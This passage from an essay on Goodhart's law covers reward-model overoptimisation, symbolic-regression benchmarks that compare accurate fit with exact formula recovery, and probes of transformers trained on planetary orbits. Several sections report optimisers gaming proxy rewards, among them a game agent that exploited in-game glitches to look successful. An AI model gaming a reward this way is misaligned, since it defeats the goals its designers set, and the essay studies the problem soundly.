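Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify what happens to the goal as the proxy rises without limit:

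- No Goodhart effect: the goal approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative.
- Benign: the goal approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy among the top scorers goes to zero.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

Under these definitions, a power-law error that is independent of a bounded goal produces only a weak effect, because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum.

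For normal variables, dependence between the goal and the error changes little. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold t is about t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This average still grows with t whenever the goal varies more than the error. It could fall only if a + c were negative, in which case the proxy would correlate negatively with the goal even before optimisation.

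Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and the largest errors occur almost only where the goal is close to 0. Selecting on the proxy drives the goal to 0, whereas with an independent error of the same tail the goal would return to its average of 1. In this example, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

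Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse if their size depends on the option's value. Suppose values are standard normal, and the model's scores have normal noise with standard deviation 2 for options within one standard deviation of the mean and no error for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre options, and the average value of the selected options levels off at 1 as selection becomes more extreme. If the same noise affected every option, that average would keep growing, so removing the errors from the best options makes extreme selection worse.

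El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the value of the goal can fall without limit under dependence. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm that shifts its user's tastes. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this shift but has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best of 100,000 candidate algorithms delivers a satisfaction of 56,539, while the one that scores highest on the measure delivers 986.

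### Do the toy models assume too much?

A common objection is that modelling a proxy as a value plus noise misdescribes how proxies fail. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, and a strong optimiser leaves those conditions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take this view of reward models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, high scores correlate with quality, but strong optimisation moves towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length dominate the score. This error is systematic and may not be independent of quality. Value-plus-noise models also treat optimisation as picking from a fixed list, whereas training changes a system gradually and may favour some kinds of high-scoring answer over others.

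I think the objection is right when the independent models are used as predictions for a particular system, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves measuring the tails of real metrics to future work. The theorems still show that average error and overall correlation are not enough to determine whether optimisation is safe. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound does not require independence or a particular noise distribution.

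### Experiments with a known reward

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held back 10% for validation. They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest, optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores.

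They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of w over the optimiser's choices, in units called nats. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

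The fall is evidence against the simplest toy model, in which the noise is independent and normal, so the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which answers leave the range of the training data.

Better-fitted proxies held up better under optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Lower error therefore gave some protection here, but no proxy became safe to optimise without limit. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and the experiment does not capture errors in human judgement.

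Huang and colleagues later extended the result to grade-school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. With a publicly available reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the model's score for the chosen answers kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form had an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the data for that proxy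 do not distinguish between √(log M) and log M.

A simple model explains why the growth is so slow. If the values of answers are independent and normal, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a divergence of K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. They conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with log M, because allowing less wastes information in the data and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

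Their model leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to another, and the gold scores they inspected were visibly skewed. The slow growth still appeared, including when random noise changed a third of the labels.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop the search before the true value falls, which with the 10,000 options means at about n = 100. But knowing when to stop requires either fresh measurements of the target or a trusted limit on the proxy's error.

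*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training on a proxy reward. The rule treats the proxy and the true reward as vectors and assumes a known maximum angle between them. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold set by the sine of that maximum angle. Past this point, at least one possible true reward within that angle of the proxy would start to fall.

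In 30,400 runs on small simulated tasks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the stopping rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task, because the rule stops optimisation once any permitted reward could start to fall, and the true reward would often have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small.

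Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimised answers and refit the reward model, though this requires more human labelling. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same in each round.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution instead of taking the maximum. If the fraction is 1%, no option becomes more than 100 times likelier than it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, its average can therefore rise at most a hundredfold, however poorly the score reflects it. For a fraction c, the Cauchy–Schwarz factor is 1/√c.

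Applied to the 10,000 options, a 1% quantiliser picks the worthless one with probability 1/100, and its choices have an average value of about 0.985. When the scores are good, it does worse than picking the top-scoring option. If values are normally distributed and the scores are perfect, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. The quantiliser also guarantees only that no outcome becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a disaster with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 could reach 1 in 10.

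### Penalties for leaving the training data

Developers of language models usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the optimised model near the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty is also lenient about rare options. Putting all the probability on the one overrated option in 10,000 costs only log 10,000 = 9.2 nats, whereas its χ² divergence is 9,999. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend penalising √χ², and prove a guarantee for it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the base policy. After scaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated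 remainder. By Cauchy–Schwarz, optimisation can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If r is 0.5 instead, the lower bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any increase.

The penalty's effect depends on what it covers as well as on its form. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the situations the policy reaches. The table gives the true reward in four of their tests (higher is better). Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

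| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

For the language model, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions. Every penalised result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer without access to the true reward could not choose the strength as well.

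A penalty also blocks good options that the base policy rarely selects. The χ² penalty captured 86% of the available improvement in glucose control but only 11% in pandemic policy.

Huang and colleagues build a χ² penalty into the sampling of answers. They prove that, with a suitable penalty strength, their method achieves the best possible guarantee for a given reward-model error, and that drawing more answers does not make the method perform worse. The developer still has to choose the penalty strength, and the best choice depends on the size of the reward model's error, which nobody can measure without the true reward.

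## Accurate fit and exact recovery in equation-discovery benchmarks

The experiments on reward models needed a second model to stand in for the true reward. Symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits the data, allows a more direct test. A researcher chooses a formula, generates data from it, gives a program only the data, and checks whether the program returns the same formula. Measuring the returned formula's prediction error as well shows how often an accurate formula is also the right one.

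### How the search works

Ordinary regression fixes the form of the function and fits its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The program stores each formula as a tree, with inputs and constants at the tips and operators such as +, × and log where the branches meet. A typical search repeats three steps:

1. Propose candidate formulas, for example by swapping branches between formulas that already fit well.
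2. Fit the constants in each candidate, usually by minimising squared error.
3. Score each candidate by its error plus λ times its complexity, often the number of nodes in the tree, and keep the best.

Without the complexity penalty, the program could keep lowering the error by adding terms.

Symbolic regression programs differ mainly in how they propose candidate formulas. PySR, Operon and gplearn use genetic programming, which mutates and recombines a population of formulas. DSR trains a neural network on each dataset, rewarding it for writing formulas that fit the data. E2E is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on synthetic formulas to write a formula directly from the data. Researchers also apply symbolic regression to the outputs of trained networks, and in one case extracted force laws from a model of planetary orbits.

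*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) points out that most search programs use numerical fit to decide where to look next. Once a formula has a low error, the program tries more formulas like it. If that formula has the wrong form, the search can keep refining a good approximation instead of finding the correct formula.

### Good fits with the wrong formula

Under Newton's law of cooling, an object's temperature falls exponentially towards that of the room:

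T(t) = T_room + (T₀ − T_room)e^(−kt)

Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes of cooling and used BIC to choose among them. The chosen polynomial was accurate over those 35 minutes, but its predictions for later times fell below room temperature. A formula that PySR found from the same data extrapolated better.

Suppose the room is at 20 °C, the object starts at 90 °C and k is 0.05 per minute. The cubic that best fits the exact temperatures over the first 35 minutes has an R² of 0.99999 and a typical error of 0.06 °C. Its prediction drops below room temperature after about 51 minutes. After an hour the prediction is 8 °C, but the true temperature is 23.5 °C.

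Testing at later times shows that the cubic is wrong, but a test outside the training range doesn't catch every wrong formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the logarithm contributes 4.6 to a total of about 10,000. If the data come from x² + log x, with x spread evenly between 1 and 100, then x² alone has an R² of 0.999998 even without noise. Testing at larger x makes the two formulas harder to tell apart. They are easy to tell apart close to zero, where log x falls without limit while x² approaches 0.

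### How ERBench tests for recovery

The ERBench benchmark scores programs on whether they recover the formula. It has 10,000 public formulas for development and 1,000 secret ones for evaluation. The public set contains 606 formulas from earlier benchmarks, 5,303 randomly generated ones, and 4,091 from other collections, most of them integer sequences.

Users download data generated by the secret formulas, run their own programs and submit the results. The website shuffles the problems, data points and input columns for each download, and returns only scores averaged over the whole set. This makes it hard to work out the formulas through repeated attempts.

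A submitted formula g counts as a recovery of the true formula f if either f − g or f/g is constant. So x² + 3 and 2x² both count as recoveries of x², but 2x² + 3 does not, because neither its difference from x² nor its ratio to x² is constant. Constants inside a function must also be right. A cooling curve with k = 0.051 instead of 0.05 fails, even though most scientists would say it has the correct form.

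ERBench checks this numerically. It evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points, with every input between −100 and 100 regardless of the training data's range, and tests whether their difference or ratio is constant. In a comparison on pairs of physics formulas, this check and computer algebra both classified every pair correctly, but the numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average and computer algebra took 2.55 seconds. The pairs were fairly easy to classify, since each wrong formula was made by replacing an input x with x + 1.

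Two other scores give partial credit. The Jaccard index divides the number of subexpressions that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. If the truth is (x + y) × z and the program returns (x + y) + z, they share four of six distinct subexpressions (x, y, z and x + y), so the index is 0.67. The tree edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one formula's expression tree into the other's. In this example the distance is 1, because only × has to be replaced with +.

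With every program at its default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas and gplearn 5%, while DSR, E2E and Operon recovered essentially none. PySR also had the highest Jaccard index, 0.49. A plain linear regression scored 0.25, about the same as DSR (0.28) and gplearn (0.27) and higher than E2E (0.17) and Operon (0.13). The linear model scores well because it is short and so contains few wrong subexpressions.

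PySR's average score of 0.49 includes the formulas it recovered. If those scored close to 1, the incorrect ones averaged only about 0.28, hardly better than the linear model. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they take the 0.49 to show that PySR's incorrect formulas share half their components with the true ones.

On a set of physics formulas from Richard Feynman's lectures, PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Noise lowered its recovery rate and more data raised it, but the number of operators mattered more than either.

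### Accuracy and recovery side by side

Benchmarks differ in whether they report recovery. SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues introduced in 2021, compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven standard regression methods. Its 122 "black-box" datasets came without a true formula, so methods could be judged on them only by accuracy and formula size. A separate track used physics formulas and measured whether methods recovered them. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) proposes a revision of SRBench, with 25 methods and 24 datasets, that ranks methods by R² and formula size. On its black-box datasets, the method with the best average rank for R² came 20th for size.

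ERBench's published results do not include accuracy, but *MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and recovery for the same five programs on SRSD-Feynman, a benchmark of 120 physics formulas with inputs drawn from physically realistic ranges. A program's formula counts as accurate if its R² on test data exceeds 0.999. In a second version of the benchmark, each dataset also contains one to three irrelevant inputs. The table combines results from the benchmark's three difficulty levels, weighted by number of formulas, and adds the recovery rates from ERBench.

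| Program | Recovered, ERBench | Recovered, SRSD-Feynman | Accurate, SRSD-Feynman | Recovered, with irrelevant inputs | Accurate, with irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 27% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| DSR | 0% | 16% | 43% | 3% | 43% |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 13% |
| Operon | 0% | 5% | 22% | 5% | 22% |
| gplearn | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| SBP-GP | not run | 3% | 72% | 0% | 71% |
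| MOSAIC-SR | not run | 54% | 76% | 50% | 73% |

SBP-GP, another genetic programming method, ranks second of 23 methods by accuracy and 18th by recovery. Someone choosing a program by R² would prefer it to PySR, although PySR recovers eight times as many formulas. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Zheng and colleagues ran SBP-GP, Operon and MOSAIC-SR themselves and copied the other four programs' figures from an earlier paper.

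DSR's results with irrelevant inputs are more striking because both sets of figures come from that same paper. On the 30 easiest formulas, adding irrelevant inputs raised the number of accurate results from 19 to 23 but cut the number of recoveries from 14 to 3, so the drop in recovery could not be detected from accuracy alone.

MOSAIC-SR, Zheng and colleagues' method, uses a transformer to sketch the structure of several formulas. It then edits them and refits their constants, keeping an edit only if it lowers the error. Finally, if any candidates have a validation error below 10⁻¹⁵ of the outcome's variance, it selects the one with the fewest operators. It also sets very small constants to zero. On the 12 formulas of the Nguyen benchmark, MOSAIC-SR and PySR each reached an error below a millionth of the variance on 11, but MOSAIC-SR recovered nine formulas and PySR only one.

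The 10⁻¹⁵ rule relies on nearly noise-free data. With ordinary measurement noise, no formula gets that close, and MOSAIC-SR selects the candidate with the lowest validation error.

### When noise favours the wrong formula

Aldeia's revision includes real measurements for which scientists already know a law, such as Edwin Hubble's 1929 data on the distances and speeds of 32 galaxies. The known laws do not reach an R² of 1 on these data, because the measurements are noisy. Some formulas the programs found were more accurate than the known law, but most of these were more complex than the law and few were simpler.

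A wrong formula can have lower error than the true one even on held-out data, because the middle term in the decomposition of squared error averages zero over the whole population but not over a small sample. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the wrong formula has the lower error on n held-out points with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √n × d/(2σ), where d is the root mean square gap between the two formulas.

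Aldeia held out a quarter of each dataset, which leaves eight galaxies for testing. On eight points, a wrong formula with d equal to half of σ would have a lower test error than the true formula about 24% of the time. With 1,000 points, this would almost never happen. A search also tries many wrong formulas, which raises the chance that at least one of them has a lower test error than the true formula.

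### Choosing the complexity penalty

A good penalty should prevent such wins without rejecting real terms. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) ranks candidate formulas by several criteria and records the true formula's position in each ranking. Ranked by training error alone, the true formula came about 62nd on average. AIC also tended to rank it low. BIC and minimum description length, which measures how many bits are needed to write the formula, favoured the shortest formulas.

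BIC penalizes only fitted constants, so x² and x² + log x get the same penalty. A description length also penalizes structure. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) sums the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols allowed at each node of the tree, then adds a penalty for each constant based on its precision. With 16 allowed symbols, each node adds 4 bits. Adding log x to x² takes three more nodes (+, log and x), or 12 bits, so the term is justified only if it improves the fit by more than 12 bits.

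No single strength of complexity penalty suits every problem. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that minimising BIC can select equations with unnecessary terms when the list of candidate terms is too large. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026), by contrast, notes that strong description-length penalties can make a search settle too early on formulas that are too simple. This happens when the penalty guides the search itself, because the search may have to pass through longer, unfinished versions of a correct formula before reaching it.

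### Language models that search for formulas

Large language models can propose formulas that suit a scientific problem because their training data includes a great deal of science. That data probably also includes the formulas in most public benchmarks, so a correct answer may come from memory. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, is designed to prevent this. Of its 239 tasks, 111 rearrange a known equation to predict a different variable, and 128 combine familiar terms with invented but plausible ones. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the benchmark's finding that general-purpose language models do much worse when they can't rely on memorized equations.

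In *InsightSR*, Ling, Cun and Chen (2026) use a language model to suggest starting formulas and transformed inputs to PySR, based on a description of the problem and its physical units. Their system recovered 95% of 100 well-known Feynman formulas. For the rearranged equations in LLM-SRBench, they report only accuracy, with every test prediction within 10% of the true value on 80% of the tasks. It is therefore unclear how much of the 95% recovery rate depended on the equations being familiar.

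*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures on the rearranged equations for several methods that use the same language model. In this paper, a formula has the right form if it matches the true equation when its constants are allowed to vary, which is more lenient than ERBench's rule.

| Method | Right form | Every prediction within 10% | Squared error / outcome variance |
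|---|---|---|---|
| LaSR | 5.4% | 45.9% | 0.0021 |
| LLM-SR | 30.6% | 38.6% | 0.0101 |
| PiT-PO | 34.2% | 46.8% | 0.0056 |

LaSR has the lowest error of the three but finds the right form far less often. On 88% of the materials-science tasks with invented terms, all of LLM-SR's predictions were within 10% of the true values, but it found the right form on only 4%.

Wang and colleagues' method, PiT-PO, trains the language model during the search. The reward is the negative logarithm of the mean squared error, minus 0.005 for each node in the formula, minus penalties for breaking physical rules. If the logarithm is natural, cutting the mean squared error tenfold raises the reward by 2.3, which equals the complexity penalty for 460 nodes. The complexity penalty alone thus does little to keep out a wrong term that improves the fit.

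The physical penalties apply to formulas that add quantities with mismatched units or are not smooth. For a turbulence problem, they also apply to formulas that break rules such as stresses falling to zero at a wall. These penalties take effect only once the error has dropped below a thousandth of its initial value, so that the search doesn't discard rough but promising formulas. PiT-PO separately penalises any term whose coefficient is at most 1% of the sum of all the coefficients' sizes.

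One test was a simulated oscillator with the equation

acceleration = 0.8 sin x − 0.5v³ − 0.2x³ − 0.5xv − x cos x

where x is position and v is velocity. PiT-PO was the only method that found this equation. With one language model, LLM-SR got essentially every test prediction within 0.1%, with an error of about 10⁻¹¹ of the variance, and still had the wrong formula. With the smaller model that PiT-PO used, its error rose from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.011 on inputs outside the training range. Wang and colleagues found that wrong terms which entered early and fitted well tended to stay in LLM-SR's formulas.

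Such terms fit because the three terms that depend only on position, 0.8 sin x − 0.2x³ − x cos x, are close to a polynomial with no sine or cosine. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, their sum differs from −0.2x + x³/6 by at most about 0.001.

The added penalties are proxies too. A check on units can't distinguish mv² from the correct ½mv² for kinetic energy. The 1% rule can penalise a real term, and whether it does may depend on the choice of units, such as metres or millimetres for length. When Wang and colleagues removed the physical penalties or the penalty on small terms, the prediction error rose, but they did not report the effect on recovery.

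Hua and colleagues provide the clearest case of training that improved fit without improving the formula. They first trained a language model on examples of data and formulas, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined R² with agreement in form with the target formula. They measured this agreement with a set of rules and with a second language model's judgement. Across all four search procedures, reinforcement learning raised R² and lowered both measures of agreement. With the best procedure, R² rose from 0.62 to 0.81 while the rule-based score fell from 0.613 to 0.607. With another, R² rose from 0.62 to 0.74 and the rule-based score fell from 0.601 to 0.538.

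Most of the drops in form are small, and some could be chance. But the large gains in R² clearly did not come from better agreement with the true formulas, even though the reward weighted form more than fit. This is milder than the specification gaming that *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects from other areas of AI, such as a video-game agent that sought out in-game hallucinations to appear successful.

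### Is exact recovery too strict?

One objection is that a computer algebra system may fail to recognise a correct answer written in an unusual way, which could count against programs that return long formulas. Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide, for every pair of formulas built from common functions, whether they are equal. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore use two checks to bound the recovery rate. Computer algebra gives a lower bound because it can miss a correct formula but never accepts a wrong one. A numerical check should give an upper bound because it can accept a wrong formula but should not miss a correct one. The two checks gave the same recovery rates in their analysis. Operon's rate was near zero even under the numerical check, so missed correct formulas are unlikely to explain its failure.

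A more practical objection is that many users don't need the exact formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept that approximation is enough for engineering. An engineer who only needs temperatures for the first 35 minutes of cooling can use the cubic just as well as the exact formula, and accuracy over that range is the right score. But the engineer should not use the cubic to predict when the object will reach room temperature.

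All-or-nothing scoring also gives a formula with one slightly wrong constant the same score as a completely wrong formula. Ignoring the values of constants, as LLM-SRBench does, fixes this when the user mainly wants the form. Partial credit for shared subexpressions is less reliable, because it can favour a short wrong formula and because a small edit can greatly change how a formula behaves. For example, (x + y) × z and (x + y) + z are one edit apart, but doubling every input quadruples the first and doubles the second.

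Recovery rates also depend on which formulas the benchmark contains. Kahlmeyer and colleagues warn that methods tuned to ERBench may favour compact laws and perform poorly in fields such as economics, where such laws may not exist. Even on ERBench, PySR at its default settings returned the wrong formula 71% of the time, so scientists using it on new data should treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

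## Accurate planetary orbits without the law of gravitation

A symbolic regression program returns a formula, which a researcher can compare with the true one. A neural network returns only predictions, so researchers need indirect tests of whether it has recovered a law. Two studies of simulated planets apply such tests to Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its star as

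F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

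An R² that high is easier to reach than it sounds, because planets move little between observations. By the study's error figures, a rule that predicts no movement has an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead, measured against each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times lower than this rule's one step ahead and 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead, so it had clearly learned the shapes of the orbits.

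Although R² is a regression score, Vafa and colleagues trained the network as a classifier. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the network assigned a probability to each bin. The training loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct bin, so placing probability on a nearby bin did not reduce the loss. They also tried continuous coordinates with squared error, but this worked less well. Their result therefore concerns accurate prediction in general and doesn't by itself show what minimising squared error would do.

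The bins also hide most of the effect of gravity. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. Over a week, the Sun's pull moves the Earth about one bin (0.0145 AU) away from where a straight line through its last two positions would put it. At 10 AU from the Sun, the pull is a hundred times weaker, so the deviation is about a hundredth of a bin. About three quarters of the simulated planets had orbits larger than 10 AU. Predicting the next bin therefore requires almost no information about force for most planets in the weekly data.

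### Fine-tuning the network to predict force

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning that they continued its training on a small new dataset with forces as the outputs. A network that already computed forces to predict orbits should need few examples. In the first test, they used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. The network predicted the other forces poorly.

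The second test used 10,000 simulated systems, each with one planet and one star, and considered only the magnitude of the force. A light planet's mass cannot be inferred from its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a proportionally stronger force but also needs proportionally more force to accelerate at the same rate. The fine-tuning data therefore needed information about each test system, so Vafa and colleagues included the force at two positions in each. This fixes the product of the two masses, so the force within a system depends only on distance.

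They then ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions, with the true masses and distance as inputs. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, which is enough to write Newton's law. Five samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, up to a constant factor:

1. (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)
2. cos(cos(2.19m₁))
3. cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
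4. sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
5. cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance, and none contains both masses.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built a simple oracle with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states. The same symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The labelled data and the symbolic regression were therefore good enough to find the law when the predictions followed it.

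The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence that the network contains five laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. When no short formula describes a function well, a small change in the sample can change which formula the search returns.

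The hidden masses do not fully explain the failure either. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 million pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre of mass, so their orbits reveal the masses. Symbolic regression on the new network's predictions gave m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

They also ran a small test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Fitting a constant divided by r² would have been enough, but most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

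### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of a planet's state. To test more generally whether a network extrapolates from that state, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. For the orbits, it works as follows:

1. Postulate a state. Under Newtonian mechanics, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Generate 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the label is a different randomly weighted sum of the state variables.
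3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset. Also fit an oracle that receives the state directly.
4. Use every fitted copy to predict the labels of the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of new inputs, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the datasets. Do this for the network and for the oracle.
6. Group the pairs by the oracle's distance and plot the network's average distance in each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the points lie on a 45-degree line.

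Many functions can fit 100 examples, so no single extrapolation is correct. The probe therefore compares pairs of predictions instead of scoring accuracy. Any extrapolation based on the state should give similar predictions for inputs with similar states, but the orbit network often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

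Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason by studying networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks chose a legal move at least 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on new tasks, however, they tended to treat different board positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. On a scale where 1 means that the network fully separates different positions, the transformer scored 0.46 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 for positions with different legal moves. Predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so the training did little to make the networks retain other information about the board.

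Across the Othello networks, better probe scores went with better performance on new tasks that depended on the board, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. But the probe can test only a state that somebody has postulated, and a low score does not identify what the network uses instead. The scores also depend on the fine-tuning as well as the network. When the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's score for separating different boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

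Another weakness of the orbit version is that its labels are weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. One can also describe the same state by the ellipse the planet follows and its place on that ellipse, but these sums are complicated to express in those terms. A network that represented ellipses might therefore score badly even if it had all the information in the Newtonian state.

### Coarse coordinates and accumulating errors

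In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked to the network's design for the cause of the failure. Their main tool was the linear probe, a linear regression that predicts a quantity from the numbers inside a network. If the probe's R² is close to 1, a weighted sum of those numbers gives the quantity almost exactly.

In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a list of 768 numbers represents each bin. Liu and colleagues found that the best weighted sum of these numbers predicted the bin's coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit this way, it broke up into four blurred clouds. The lists start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours during training. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the gap between R² and 1 grew as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and fell as the amount of data to the power 1.15.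 Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same R².

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because computing a force requires an accurate distance, but that seems too strong. The bin fixes the coordinate to within 0.0143 AU, and the network could not have predicted positions so well without using that information. An R² of 0.86 shows that the coordinates are not laid out along a line, and Liu and colleagues accept that the network could store them nonlinearly.

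Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but they let errors build up when the network generates an orbit. The network trains on true past positions, then has to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions, and the simulated planet often falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the best noise level, training on squared error gave more accurate orbits than classification at every data size they tried. Without noise, it could do worse than classification when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

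### Two positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the network did not represent the force precisely while it could see a long history. Liu and colleagues then varied its context length, the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step Δt, the motion of a planet with acceleration a follows approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + aΔt²

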